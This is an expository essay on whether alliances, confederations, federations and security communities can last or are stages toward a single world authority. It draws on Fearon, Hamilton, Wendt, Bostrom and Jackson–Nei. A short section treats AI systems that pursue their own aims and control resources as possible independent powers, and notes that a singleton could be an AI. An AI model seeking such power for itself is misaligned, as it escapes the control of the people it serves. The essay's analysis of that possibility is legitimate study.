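# Alliances, federations and security communities: stable alternatives to a single world authority, or stages on the way to one

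## What lies between independent powers and a single world authority

Rival powers that do not want to merge have often signed defensive alliances, sent delegates to common councils, set up central governments with limited powers, or accepted the protection of a stronger neighbour. Political thinkers have long disagreed about whether such arrangements can last. Some hold that they can endure if their members build them well. Others think that each one eventually falls apart or becomes a single government over everyone. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes the question more important, because it may give great power to a few states and companies, and neither war among them nor rule by one of them is attractive.

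The range runs from anarchy to a single world authority. In political science, anarchy means that no authority stands above the powers to enforce agreements between them; it does not imply disorder. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms treaties under anarchy, though no court or police force could have made either comply. A single world authority is one decision-maker at the highest level, able to prevent challenges to its rule. If it is a government, it is usually called a world state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a wider term, singleton, for any decision-maker of this kind, and expects one to form eventually. No example exists on a world scale. The nearest are regional, such as the kingdom of Qin, which had conquered its rivals in China by 221 BC.

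### The forms in between

Four questions separate the forms.

| Form | Who commands the forces? | Who can tax? | Whom can the common body coerce? | May members leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | Each power | Each power | No common body exists | There is nothing to leave |
| Alliance | Each member | Each member | Nobody | Yes, on the treaty's terms |
| Hierarchical alliance | Each member, under the protector's influence | Each member | Nobody, but the protector can press its dependants | Only if the protector tolerates it |
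| Confederation | Mostly the members, who send contingents | The members | Member governments, and only with other members' help | Often not on paper, often yes in practice |
| Federation | Mainly the centre | Both levels | Individual people | Usually not |
| Single world authority | The authority | The authority | Everyone | No |

In an alliance, powers promise each other military help or restraint by treaty but keep their own governments and forces. France and Russia formed one in the 1890s. France was to field 1.3 million men against Germany and Russia 700,000 or 800,000, with no guarantee beyond each other's promise.

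In a hierarchical alliance, a dominant power protects weaker ones in return for some control over their policy. Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, places security relations on a continuum from anarchic alliances to hierarchic empires. He measures hierarchy by residual control, roughly the right to decide whatever the agreement left open. More hierarchy gives the partners fewer chances to cheat but takes more resources to run. Lake illustrates the theory with the early postwar blocs, the American one in Western Europe and the Soviet one in the East. Two attempts to withdraw show how far apart the blocs were on this continuum. France pulled its forces out of NATO's joint command in 1966 and told the allied troops to leave, which they did. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was quitting the Warsaw Pact, Soviet tanks brought down its government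 within days. Hierarchy does not rest on force alone, though. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, bases authority on an exchange between the dominant state and the citizens of the subordinate one.

A confederation is a standing union whose common body acts on member governments and depends on them for money, troops and enforcement. The thirteen American states formed one from 1781 to 1789. Their Congress could declare war and ask the states to pay for it, but it could not tax anyone. Under the Articles of Confederation the union was perpetual, so formally no state could leave.

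In a federation, by contrast, a central government and member governments each rule the same people directly, each with protected powers. William Riker's 1964 definition, which *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) takes as its starting point, is similar: two levels of government over the same land and people, at least one matter on which each level decides alone, and some guarantee of that autonomy. Five years after the United States became a federation in 1789, President Washington marched nearly 13,000 men against farmers in western Pennsylvania who refused to pay a federal tax on whiskey. The federal government could act against the farmers directly, without having to coerce the state of Pennsylvania.

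Those soldiers, however, came from the militias of four states. Filippov and colleagues point out that the United States relied largely on state militias until the middle of the nineteenth century, and for decades before 1913 had no central bank, so control of the army and the currency is not a reliable test of whether a union is a federation. Taxation is not a reliable test either. In their figures for 1997, governments below the national level collected 52.3% of all revenue in Canada and 15.2% in Malaysia, and both countries are federations. The distinction therefore depends mainly on the third question in the table, whether the central authority deals with people directly, as in a federation, or relies on member governments, as in a confederation.

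Rules on leaving vary too. Ethiopia's 1995 constitution grants a right to secede, while Filippov and colleagues consider a ban on secession essential. In practice, much depends on a member's exit option (what it could expect to get by leaving), whatever the constitution allows.

A security community is a group of states or peoples that dependably expect not to settle disputes by war. It does not fit in the table because it is defined by expectations rather than powers. The political scientist Karl Deutsch made such communities a subject of research in the 1950s. A security community is pluralistic if its members keep separate governments, as the United States and Canada do, and amalgamated if they share one, as the American states do. Allies do not always form a security community, and countries without an alliance can form one.

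Real unions often fit more than one row of the table. The European Union has courts whose rulings bind individuals, but its members keep their armies and nearly all their taxes. *Beyond anarchy* (McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon 2018) replaces the single line with three dimensions: how uniform the members' bargains with the centre are, how much autonomy the centre has, and whether authority flows mainly from the members or from the centre. The eight resulting ideal types include federations and confederations, some with the same terms for every member and others with special terms for some. This finer scheme probably describes the European Union or the old British Empire better than the table does, but the four questions are enough for asking how much a union can make its members do.

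### Why a better bargain can fail

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have shared, so some division of what they are fighting over should leave both better off than fighting. The central puzzle in Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is why rational leaders fail to agree on one. Fearon argues that anarchy, the absence of an authority above states, explains why states can fight but not why they would choose something so destructive. He gives two main explanations. One is that leaders hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, and have reason to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

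Suppose powers A and B divide 100 in each of four periods. If they go to war, each side loses 10 once, and the winner takes everything in all remaining periods. B has a 50% chance of winning a war today. After the first period, its chance drops to 20% and stays there.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War in period one (400 at stake) | 190 | 190 |
| Even split in all four periods | 200 | 200 |
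| War in period two (300 at stake) | 230 | 50 |

Both sides would do better with the even split than with war, and A would gladly promise it. But once the first period is over, A would get only 150 from the even split over the remaining three, and could expect 230 from a war. A will then demand more, and B will have to accept any terms that leave it at least the 50 it could get by fighting then. B can therefore get at most 150 from peace, with the whole 100 in the first period, if A is generous, and 50 afterwards. B fights now because it can expect 190 from doing so.

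The figure of 150 assumes that A dictates terms as soon as it is strong. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a looser limit, under which A need only receive what it could win by fighting. B could then keep as much as 70 in the later periods, or 170 in all, which is still too little. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what peace saves. Here the value of war to A rises by 40, from 190 to 230, while peace saves the two sides only 20 in total.

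The pace of the shift matters as much as its size. If B loses the same 30 points in three equal steps, to 40%, then 30%, then 20%, the reason for war disappears. A war in period two would then be worth 110 to B. With up to 100 on offer before that, B could get as much as 210 by waiting, so A can offer enough to make waiting better than fighting. On Powell's limit, the two could also settle if war were more destructive. If each side lost 25 by fighting, peace would save 50, which is more than the shift of 40.

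Both sides in this story know the odds and each other's motives, and neither is unusually greedy. As Fearon stresses, B, the declining side, fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown, not a later attack by A. It is less clear how often real wars start this way. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In Fearon's more careful account of 1914, German leaders dreaded the growth of Russian power, and this made them readier to run risks. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the preventive motive can hardly have caused the war alone.

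A shift in power can come from letting the other side strike first, not only from growth. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In Powell's formula, a small first-strike advantage can be enough to prevent a bargain. If war destroys a tenth of the prize and the sides are patient, bargaining fails when each would win 56% of the time by striking first and 44% by striking second. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been enough to start a war, since European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the weapons that supposedly made waiting fatal. Strategic territory can also shift power suddenly. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin, partly because it did not trust him to stop there.

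There are two broad ways out. One is for the rising power to limit itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not always do this, given that states have set up demilitarized zones and given up arms programmes to calm their neighbours. In the example, A would have to stay weak enough that B's chance never fell below about a third, and B would have to be able to verify this. The other is an enforcer, which could be a common government, that punishes A for breaking the even split. But a centre strong enough to hold A to the bargain may also be strong enough to do to both of them what A would have done to B. The political theorist Daniel Deudney uses the term negarchy for an order in which the members and the centre check each other, so that neither anarchy nor domination results.

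### Three senses of "stable"

Arguments about whether unions last often confuse three meanings of "stable". An arrangement can be stable in the sense that it survives, that it keeps the peace among its members, or that it keeps its form, without drifting towards more or less central power.

A union can survive without keeping the peace, as the American union did from 1861 to 1865. Sweden and Norway, which had shared a king since 1814, dissolved their union in 1905 without a war, so the peace outlasted the union. A union can also survive and stay peaceful while turning into something else. Filippov and colleagues report that in the United States national revenue was 0.6 times state and local revenue in 1902, and about equal to it a century later. Over a longer period the country also gained a national income tax, directly elected senators and a Supreme Court with power to strike down federal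 laws. The American federation has therefore centralized, meaning that powers have shifted lastingly from the member governments to the common one.

Scholars define stability differently. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, call a system stable if it is likely that the system keeps its essential characteristics, no nation comes to dominate it, most of its members survive, and no large war occurs. Filippov and colleagues require less permanence. They call a federation stable if it adapts peacefully and under rules set beforehand, which allows a good deal of gradual change but rules out an active secessionist movement. They also concede that stability is hard to define, and wonder whether they would have called the Soviet Union stable even in 1990, a year before it broke up.

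The third sense matters most in deciding whether these unions are lasting alternatives or passing stages. A confederation that avoids collapse by becoming a federation may have served its members well, but it is evidence that confederations are a stage. The philosophical article *What is stability?* (2003) distinguishes constancy, where nothing changes, from resilience, where a thing recovers after a disturbance, and argues that neither can be defined through the other. A union may recover from every crisis and still move a little closer to central rule each time.

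### AI-empowered actors

Nearly all the evidence on alliances, federations and security communities concerns states. The newer question is about AI-empowered actors, meaning states, companies, factions or AI systems whose military or economic power rests mainly on advanced AI. The United States or China could become one, and so could a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a faction inside a government or company that gained control of its most capable AI systems. An AI system would be one if it pursued its own aims and controlled enough resources to matter. A middle power is a state with substantial resources that does not develop frontier AI itself.

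Companies have no armies and are subject to a state's laws, so two American AI companies are not in anarchy towards each other as the United States and China are. The existing theory applies most easily to states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them reaches superintelligence, and attributes more of that risk to commitment problems than to bluffing.

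AI-empowered actors might grow faster than the states in the historical record. A population takes decades to double and an army takes years to train, whereas a better algorithm or a new data centre can add to an AI developer's strength in months. These actors might also copy themselves. A trained AI system is a file that can run in thousands of instances wherever there is enough hardware, and each copy starts with the same dispositions as the original. It is not obvious whether a thousand such copies would be one member of a union or a thousand.

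The third difference is that their code might be readable. A government cannot inspect a rival cabinet to learn what it will decide next year, but it could conceivably inspect a program to learn this, provided the owner shows the version that is really running. This is hard with today's systems because they consist of billions of numbers set by training rather than rules that someone wrote down, and researchers can so far only partly interpret them.

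## The view that intermediate forms are stages on the way to one authority

Some writers think that alliances and confederations cannot last, because each has a defect that only a stronger common authority can repair. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument of this kind in two newspaper essays, numbers 15 and 16 of *The Federalist Papers*, which he wrote in December 1787 to persuade New York to ratify the new American constitution.

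### A union that can command only governments

Hamilton starts from the premise that a law without a penalty is only advice. Courts and their officers can punish a person but not a state, so the only penalty for a disobedient state is armed force. The Congress of the American confederation, which could make demands only of state governments, therefore had to choose between tolerating disobedience and making war on its own members.

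He also gives reasons to expect disobedience. Governments resent outside control, and they judge each common measure by its local effects. Shame restrains them less than it restrains an individual, since many people share the blame. Refusal also spreads, because if one state pays less than its share, the others ask why they should pay more.

Hamilton thought war on the offending states would seldom help. Several states would usually be in arrears at once, with good reason to defend one another, and a large state could win over its neighbours or call in a foreign power. An army strong enough to force the large states to obey would mean military despotism, and he doubted that the states would ever pay for one. He thought it more likely that the obedient states would refuse to fight and the union would gradually dissolve.

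His remedy was a union that acts on individual citizens through its own courts and officers. A state government could then no longer block a common measure by doing nothing. It would have to resist openly, and its own judges and voters might not support it.

The same difficulty arose among the great powers in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented, the United Nations Security Council would punish any state with a secret bomb project, and no member could veto the punishment. Craig recounts in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that the Soviet Union had such a project and both governments knew it, so Stalin would have invited an attack by accepting the plan. The American military chiefs thought that even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was not enough. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly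 of war-making weapons could end the nuclear danger, because a weaker body could not coerce a nuclear power without risking a war. But he also expects states to reject a world government that one of them dominates. In 1946 both powers preferred to stay independent, so the plan's failure did not push them towards a world government.

Hamilton's argument is strong against unions whose members must make sacrifices to obey, but weaker against leagues that require little of them. He accepted that independent nations could make treaties for precisely stated purposes, though he thought such treaties unreliable. His remedy, a federation, is itself an intermediate form. The American confederation became a federation, but the two essays don't imply that a federation must go on to absorb its members or that several federations must merge.

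### From half a million polities to fewer than two hundred

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he calls this trend almost irresistible and says it would clearly end in the political unification of the world.

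He attributes the trend to war in places that the losers could not escape. A defeated village in the Amazon forest could move and clear new land, but one in the river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, had to stay and submit. Victorious villages in those valleys grew into chiefdoms, and the stronger chiefdoms conquered the weaker until some valleys became kingdoms.

One step in this process closely resembles Hamilton's problem, because rulers depended on subordinates who could withhold support. Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, ruled conquered districts through their old chiefs. Around 1560 one district stopped paying tribute, and Coosa sent a punitive expedition against it with Spanish help. Half a century later in Virginia, the ruler Powhatan avoided this trouble in his 163 villages by replacing the independent local chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers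 and sons.

If the number of units in Carneiro's figures fell at a constant rate, it halved about every 310 years and would reach one around AD 4350. Carneiro himself says only that a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands". Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, fitted a curve to 289 archaeological cases covering 12,000 years and concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000.

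*How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) uses an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight. If one state held half the world's land and two others held a quarter each, the effective number would be about 2.7. Taagepera and Nemčok extrapolate trends over 5,000 years and project a single state around the year 3700 by area and 5000 by population, or by 4600 when they also use the size of the largest states. They stress that projections are not predictions, and that the number of states has often changed greatly within a hundred years.

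The starting figures are rough. The political scientist Alexander Wendt cites Carneiro for 600,000 units in 1000 BC, which would move the constant-rate date to about AD 4000. A larger problem is that the number of units fell mainly through conquest. Carneiro writes that "Societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty," though an earlier version of the claim, which *Sociocultural Systems* quotes, makes an exception for overriding outside pressure. With or without that exception, a long record of conquest is weak evidence of whether alliances and confederations grow into states. Nuclear weapons have also made the conquest of one great power by another far more dangerous than conquest was for the chiefs of Peru.

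### Wendt's five stages

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that a world state, meaning a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, will form even without conquest. He expects this to happen because rivalry under anarchy makes weapons ever more destructive, and because people and groups struggle for recognition, meaning that others accept them as having standing and rights. Wendt concedes that weapons alone would not be enough, since nuclear powers may prefer to deter one another, as they did in the Cold War, so his theory depends heavily on the desire for recognition.

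Wendt starts with a system of states that regard each other as enemies without rights. A strong state may conquer a weak one, or two equals may wear each other out until they agree to recognize each other, which is roughly how he reads the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. Conquest could in principle continue until one empire ruled the world. But if the empire refused to recognize the peoples it had conquered, they would try to break away, and anarchy would return.

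States that recognize one another's right to exist form a society of states, but they still fight limited wars for territory or other gains. Better weapons make these wars more destructive, and citizens are less willing to die in them when their nation's survival is not at stake. Governments under this pressure learn to settle disputes peacefully. Wendt calls the result world society, which amounts to a worldwide pluralistic security community.

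World society has no protection against a member that turns aggressive, perhaps after a revolution, because no member has a duty to help the victim. Suppose states A and B live in peace and C threatens only B. If C conquered B, A would have a hostile army on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to defend B. States that understand this should survive more often. Wendt expects mutual defence to spread in this way until it becomes universal collective security.

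Collective security still depends on consent. A member can leave and rearm, and each government keeps the right to decide that some foreigners are enemies whom it may kill. Wendt considers recognition incomplete if it depends on someone's goodwill, so he expects people to press for an authority that can enforce it. Great powers have the most to lose from such an authority, but he thinks they will eventually accept it, because small states and armed groups will get more destructive weapons, and because smaller powers can federate into new great powers and start further arms races.

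Wendt argues that a world state would end the pressure because it could protect everyone's standing and prevent secession. He replies to the usual worry that it would become a tyranny by arguing that a despotic world state would deny its subjects equal recognition, and so would be no more stable than an empire.

The step from collective security to a world state matters most for the theory, but the evidence for it is thin. Wendt came to think that this step also needed a moral argument, and in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015) he appeals to the democratic principle that power should be accountable to the people it affects. Iraqis had no say in the American decision to invade their country in 2003, and he thinks democracies cannot go on defending such a gap between their principles and their conduct. Yet he finds the same inconsistency in immigration controls, which democracies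 have kept for generations, so people can evidently live with such a contradiction for a long time.

### Why the number of states has risen

The number of states has risen over the last two centuries, contrary to Carneiro's trend. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2015) uses a standard list that has 23 states in 1816, 75 in 1950 and 192 in 2003. Part of the early rise comes from how the list was compiled. Before 1920 it includes only states to which Britain and France sent diplomatic missions, so China and Japan do not appear until 1860. But the increase after 1950 is real, and came mostly from the end of the colonial empires and later from the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

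The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore argue in *The Size of Nations* (2003) and earlier papers that the best size for a state balances two effects of being large. In their theory, a large state shares the fixed costs of government and defence among more taxpayers, but it also contains people who want different things, so one set of policies suits many of them badly.

In their simplest model, people live evenly spread along a line, and those who live further apart disagree more. The line is divided into N equal states, each with its government in the middle. If k is the cost of running one state divided by the world's population, the average person pays kN towards fixed costs. The average person also loses 100/N from unsuitable policies, since people in larger states live further from their government on average. (The 100 is an arbitrary measure of how much people disagree.) The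 sum of the two is lowest when N is 10 divided by the square root of k.

| Number of states | Total cost per person if k = 1 | Total cost per person if k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 21.25 |
| 10 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 40 | 42.5 | 12.5 |

If the cost of running a state, k, falls by three quarters, the best number of states doubles from 10 to 20. A single world state would be better than two only if k rose above 50.

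In this theory, peace makes small states more viable by lowering the cost of defence, and open trade does so by letting their firms sell abroad, so they no longer need a large home market. The theory fits the period after 1950 fairly well. In Jackson and Nei's figures, wars per country fell from 0.012 a year between 1820 and 1959 to 0.004 between 1960 and 2000, while trade grew quickly. This does not prove the theory, since the colonial empires also fell because their subjects fought them and two world wars had weakened the European powers.

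Growth in trade can thus support opposite forecasts. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, cite a rise in world trade from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022 as a reason to expect global governance within a few centuries. On Alesina and Spolaore's account, the same rise lowers the economic cost of being a small country. Both forecasts could be right, because Jebari and Adler count a closely connected union of states, like the European one, as a world system of governance. But if such a union lasted, it would give little support to the view that intermediate forms are stages on the way to one authority, because it would itself be an intermediate form that had survived.

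Wendt replies that colonial empires were bound to break up because they refused to recognize their subjects as equals, and that only peoples who have gained recognition can freely accept a larger authority. He therefore counts the new states as evidence for a world state. The number of states is a poor test of his theory, because he can explain both a fall and a rise.

Alesina and Spolaore's reply is also limited, because their model concerns governments that provide many services, whereas Wendt's world state could leave schools, taxes and culture to its members, and even let them keep armies under common command. If such an authority guaranteed peace, small states beneath it would be cheaper to run, and there might be more of them. Control over force is therefore a better test of Wendt's view than the number of states, and the record since 1945 is discouraging for him, since no nuclear power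 has handed its weapons to a common body.

### Inevitable, or only likely?

Wendt allows that the world may skip stages or fall back, as he thinks it did in the Second World War. His guess that the process will take 100 to 200 years is not part of the theory. He compares it to a puppy growing into a dog, which happens unless illness or death prevents it. But people know how puppies develop because they have watched many grow up, whereas there is only one international system, and Wendt admits that its final state is hard to know in advance.

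Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that the theory leaves too little to human choice. The objection is awkward for Wendt, a leading constructivist, because constructivists hold that people can change the shared ideas that shape world politics. Wendt answers that people still choose the path and the pace. His argument still has a gap, because his reasons show how each stage could fail but not why a failed system of collective security would advance to a world state rather than return to rival alliances. He needs any such return to be temporary and the final step to be close to permanent.

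In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom proposes that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His hypothesis is explicit about permanence, since a singleton can by definition defeat any challenger. He points to the long growth of political units and to technologies, such as better surveillance, that could help one authority prevent challenges. A large lead in AI might be another route. The singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI system or a set of norms with effective enforcement.

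The argument depends heavily on permanence. Suppose that a singleton has a 1% chance of forming in any century and never ends once it has formed. One will then form eventually, even if history has no direction, but it would take about 6,900 years for the chance that one has formed to reach one half. If the singleton also had a 1% chance of collapsing in each century, the world would in the long run spend only about half its time under one. Bostrom's definition rules out such a collapse, but a definition cannot show that a real authority would be that secure. Wendt allows that outside shocks could break a world state. Authorities can also fail from within, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, when it broke up along the borders of its republics without a foreign invasion.

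The long waiting time also makes it hard to distinguish a stage from a lasting alternative. The old Swiss Confederation lasted for about five centuries before the French invaded in 1798, and knowing it was temporary would have been no use to someone born in its third century. If a stage can last for any length of time, no surviving union can count against the theory. Wendt's guess would allow a test by about 2200, but he says his argument does not depend on it. The extrapolations also give dates, but a union that lasted until AD 3700 would be a lasting alternative by any practical standard.

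### What the view predicts that its rivals deny

The claim that unions are stages on the way to one authority is easier to test if it concerns the direction in which a union changes over its lifetime. Hamilton's argument implies that a union that asks its members to obey rules that require sacrifice should either gain power over individual citizens or find its members ignoring it, and should not remain halfway for generations. If unions are stages, powers that move to the centre in a crisis should tend to stay there. Defenders of Deudney's negarchy deny this because they think members and centre can keep checking each other.

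Balance-of-power theorists expect the last few great powers to block one another indefinitely, while Wendt expects even those powers to accept a common authority over their weapons.

Wendt predicts that when states have stopped preparing for war with each other, their citizens will eventually want a common authority to make the peace enforceable. Believers in pluralistic security communities see no need for one. Norway and Sweden, whose union ended peacefully in 1905, now both belong to NATO, which fits the step towards mutual defence in Wendt's theory, but neither has tried to restore a common government.

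## The view that independent powers and alliances can balance each other indefinitely

European governments formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, and the last two defeated Napoleon. In January 1815, while Napoleon was in exile on Elba, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against Russia and Prussia, their allies of the year before. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' need for power and security, see this as normal. In their view, states combine against any power that threatens to dominate and separate when the danger has passed, so several independent powers always remain even though no alliance is permanent.

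Hans Morgenthau argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that a balance of power arises whenever several nations compete for power, because some want to keep the existing distribution and others want to overturn it. The balance protects the independence of the great powers, but it does not keep the peace, since war is one way states restore it. It also does not protect every weaker state. In the eighteenth century Russia, Prussia and Austria kept their power roughly equal by taking territory from Poland, until by 1795 none was left. Morgenthau did not think a balance of power was good enough for the nuclear age. He believed that lasting peace would require a world state, but that people were nowhere near ready to support one.

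Kenneth Waltz's version of this view, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), assumes only anarchy and states that want to survive. A state that fears a stronger one can build up its own forces, copy the stronger state's methods or look for allies. Waltz expected states with a free choice to join the weaker side, because the stronger side endangers them. He thought this was true of every period. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, quote his rule that "hegemony leads to balance" and his view that American dominance after the Cold War was unnatural. In a later article, Waltz accepts that nuclear weapons have transformed how some states protect themselves, but argues that states still live under anarchy and must look after themselves.

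### The two fears of an ally

Balancing through alliances works only if allies come to each other's aid. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two fears that allies have to weigh. One is abandonment, where a partner may stay out of the war, leave the alliance or change sides. The other is entrapment, where a state has to fight for an ally's interests that it does not share.

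A government in an alliance may fear both losing its partner and being drawn into its partner's war, and easing one fear tends to make the other worse. A firm promise of support keeps the partner loyal, but it also lets the partner take greater risks and makes it harder for the government to stay out if those risks lead to war. A vague promise leaves the government free to stay out but gives the partner a reason to look for a better ally.

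In July 1914, Austria-Hungary was Germany's only dependable ally among the great powers, and German leaders feared losing it if they held it back from punishing Serbia for the murder of the Austrian heir. On 5 July they promised to support whatever Austria decided. Within a month Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

Standing up to a rival reassures an ally but may provoke the rival, while conciliation may calm the rival but make the ally fear abandonment. Snyder finds the whole dilemma more severe when there are several great powers, as between 1904 and 1914, than when there are two, because an ally can usually find another partner among several. In the Cold War, West Germany could hardly defect to Moscow, and the United States needed to keep Western Europe on its side. Snyder thinks a major reason NATO's quarrels of the early 1980s dragged on is that the allies had little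 fear of losing one another.

### A model of who can attack whom

The economists Jackson and Nei ask whether there is any pattern of alliances that no country has a reason to disturb. In their model each country has a given military strength, and an alliance is a link that lets two countries act together. An aggressor can attack with any of its own allies, even if those allies have no links to each other. The target fights alongside whichever of its allies have not joined the attack. This rule fits the historical record fairly well. Of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least three countries on one side, none set one fully allied bloc against another.

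The attackers win if their combined strength is greater than the defenders' strength multiplied by a number γ (gamma), which is above 1 if defence has the advantage and below 1 if attack does. A country is vulnerable if some aggressor could put together a winning attack on it. A network of alliances is war-stable if it meets three conditions:

- No country is vulnerable.
- No two countries without an alliance could form one and then, with their other allies, conquer somebody.
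- No alliance is superfluous, so a country that dropped any of its alliances would become vulnerable.

The third condition reflects the cost of alliances, since countries will not pay for one that they do not need.

Suppose three powers, A, B and C, are equally strong and neither attack nor defence has an advantage, so γ is 1. Then only four patterns are possible, not counting those that differ only in the powers' names.

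| Alliances | Why the pattern is not stable |
|---|---|
| None | A and B can form an alliance and defeat C |
| A with B | A and B can defeat C |
| A with B, and B with C | B can join either ally and defeat the other |
| All three pairs | Any two can defeat the third |

Whatever alliances exist, some pair can defeat the third power, either at once or after forming one new alliance. If defenders fight at least twice as effectively as attackers (γ is 2 or more), two attackers can no longer beat one defender. No power is then vulnerable or needs an ally, so the only stable pattern is the one without alliances.

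Jackson and Nei prove that the same is true for three or more countries, however unequal they are. No network with even one alliance is war-stable. A world without alliances can be war-stable, but only if the weakest country could hold off the two strongest together. If the two strongest had strengths of 5 and 4 and the weakest had a strength of 1, γ would have to be at least 9.

The proof is that an enemy has reason to recruit any ally a state needs. Suppose A pays for an alliance with B because, without B, an aggressor D and its partners would overrun A. B cannot already be D's ally, because then D could recruit B against A and A would be vulnerable now. So D can offer B an alliance and a share of the spoils. If B accepts, it joins the attack instead of defending A, and A falls.

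This is a problem for the kind of coalition realists rely on. Suppose A has a strength of 4, B and C have 2 each, and γ is 1. If B and C ally, they match A exactly, and neither side can beat the other. But A can then offer B a share of C, and A and B together would have 6 against C's 2. Making B and C a little stronger does not help, because their alliance could then conquer A.

A realist would answer that B should refuse the offer, because once C was gone, B would face A alone with half A's strength. The objection is fair because the countries in the model look only one step ahead. But B also has to trust C to refuse the same offer, and if it doubts that C will, it may do better to accept first. Jackson and Nei raise a similar doubt about collective security, which depends on every state resisting temptation and helping to punish any aggressor. Several small wars since 1945 have brought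 no such general response.

### How trade changes the result

In a second version of the model, a link also lets two countries trade. The link is then worth keeping even when neither country needs it for defence, and a country that conquers its partner loses a market.

The three equal powers from the earlier example, with γ at 1, form a stable network if all three ally and trade with one another, each trading relationship is worth 20 to each partner, and conquering C would bring spoils of 30. If A and B attacked C together and split the spoils, each would gain 15 but lose 20 in trade, so they leave C alone. If A attacked without B to keep the whole 30, B would come to C's aid and A would lose.

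With more countries, trade can support dense networks like today's. Jackson and Nei consider identical countries that each do best with the same number of trading partners, d. If losing a trading partner costs at least half the spoils of conquering one, any network in which every country has d partners is stable as long as γ is at least (d + 1)/(d − 1). This threshold is 1.67 for four partners and 1.22 for ten, and ten is close to the average number of allies per country after 1950. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, and the three powers above are stable with a lower γ.

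Some networks can be stable even when the spoils are large, provided that countries share few partners, because an aggressor can recruit a target's partners only if they are also its own. If each country has ten partners and no two countries have more than two in common, a γ of 1.57 is enough for stability.

### Alliance costs, trade and nuclear weapons

The first version of the model assumes that alliances take resources to maintain and bring only security or conquest. If countries had another reason to keep alliances they don't currently need, the third condition would no longer matter. Three equal powers with γ at 1 would still have no stable pattern of alliances, because every pattern already fails one of the other two conditions. But with many countries and some defensive advantage, another reason to keep alliances would help in the same way as trade. A shared ideology, a joint headquarters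 or plain habit might be reason enough, and Jackson and Nei say that the explanation needs trade "or some other consideration".

The data on trade only partly fit Jackson and Nei's account. Goods exports were 11.9% of world output in 1913, just before the First World War, 7.1% in 1950 and 11.7% in 1973. Wars became much rarer after 1950, so the calmer period began before trade had regained its old importance. Jackson and Nei also find that, between 1950 and 2000, having ten more trading partners was associated with less than half the odds of being at war. This estimate is statistically weak, and they accept that such figures cannot prove that trade caused the peace.

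Nuclear weapons, the obvious rival explanation, cannot by themselves explain today's relative peace and widespread alliances. Jackson and Nei reply that their theorem holds for any military technology. If every country had nuclear weapons, perhaps no attack could succeed, but then no country would need allies. In fact, few countries have nuclear weapons, most of the others still live in relative peace, and alliances are common.

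This reply is weaker than it looks, because the theorem allows for any assumption about who would win a war but assumes that winning is worth the losses. A country that conquered a nuclear rival and lost its own largest cities would still count as the winner in the model. If nuclear weapons remove the gains from war, they could keep the peace between the countries that have them even without trade, though this would not explain why countries have so many allies.

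### When balancing failed

Kaufman and colleagues present eight studies of balancing outside modern Europe, in systems including ancient India, pre-Columbian Mesoamerica and early modern East Asia. The outcome "over and over again" was hegemony, which they define as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others. They give several reasons why balancing fails. Every state benefits when another stops the strongest, so each would rather leave the fighting to others. It is often hard to tell early on which state is the real danger. A rising power can also reward states that stand aside.

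All of this happened in China before the Qin conquest. In 284 BC Qin joined several other states in crushing Qi, the one state that could then match it. Qin later made friends with distant states while attacking nearby ones, and bribed ministers at rival courts. The other states formed alliances against Qin more than once, the last in 241 BC, but none held together. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another. Qi, the furthest away, stood by until it was the only one left.

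In Greece, states invited in the power that would later rule them. Around 201 BC Pergamon and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome beat Philip in 197 BC with Greek help, then beat the Seleucid king Antiochus III with Philip's help, and abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BC. Pergamon and Rhodes had balanced against Philip when Rome was the greater danger. Kaufman and colleagues point out that siding with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour can be reasonable, because the neighbour is the more immediate threat.

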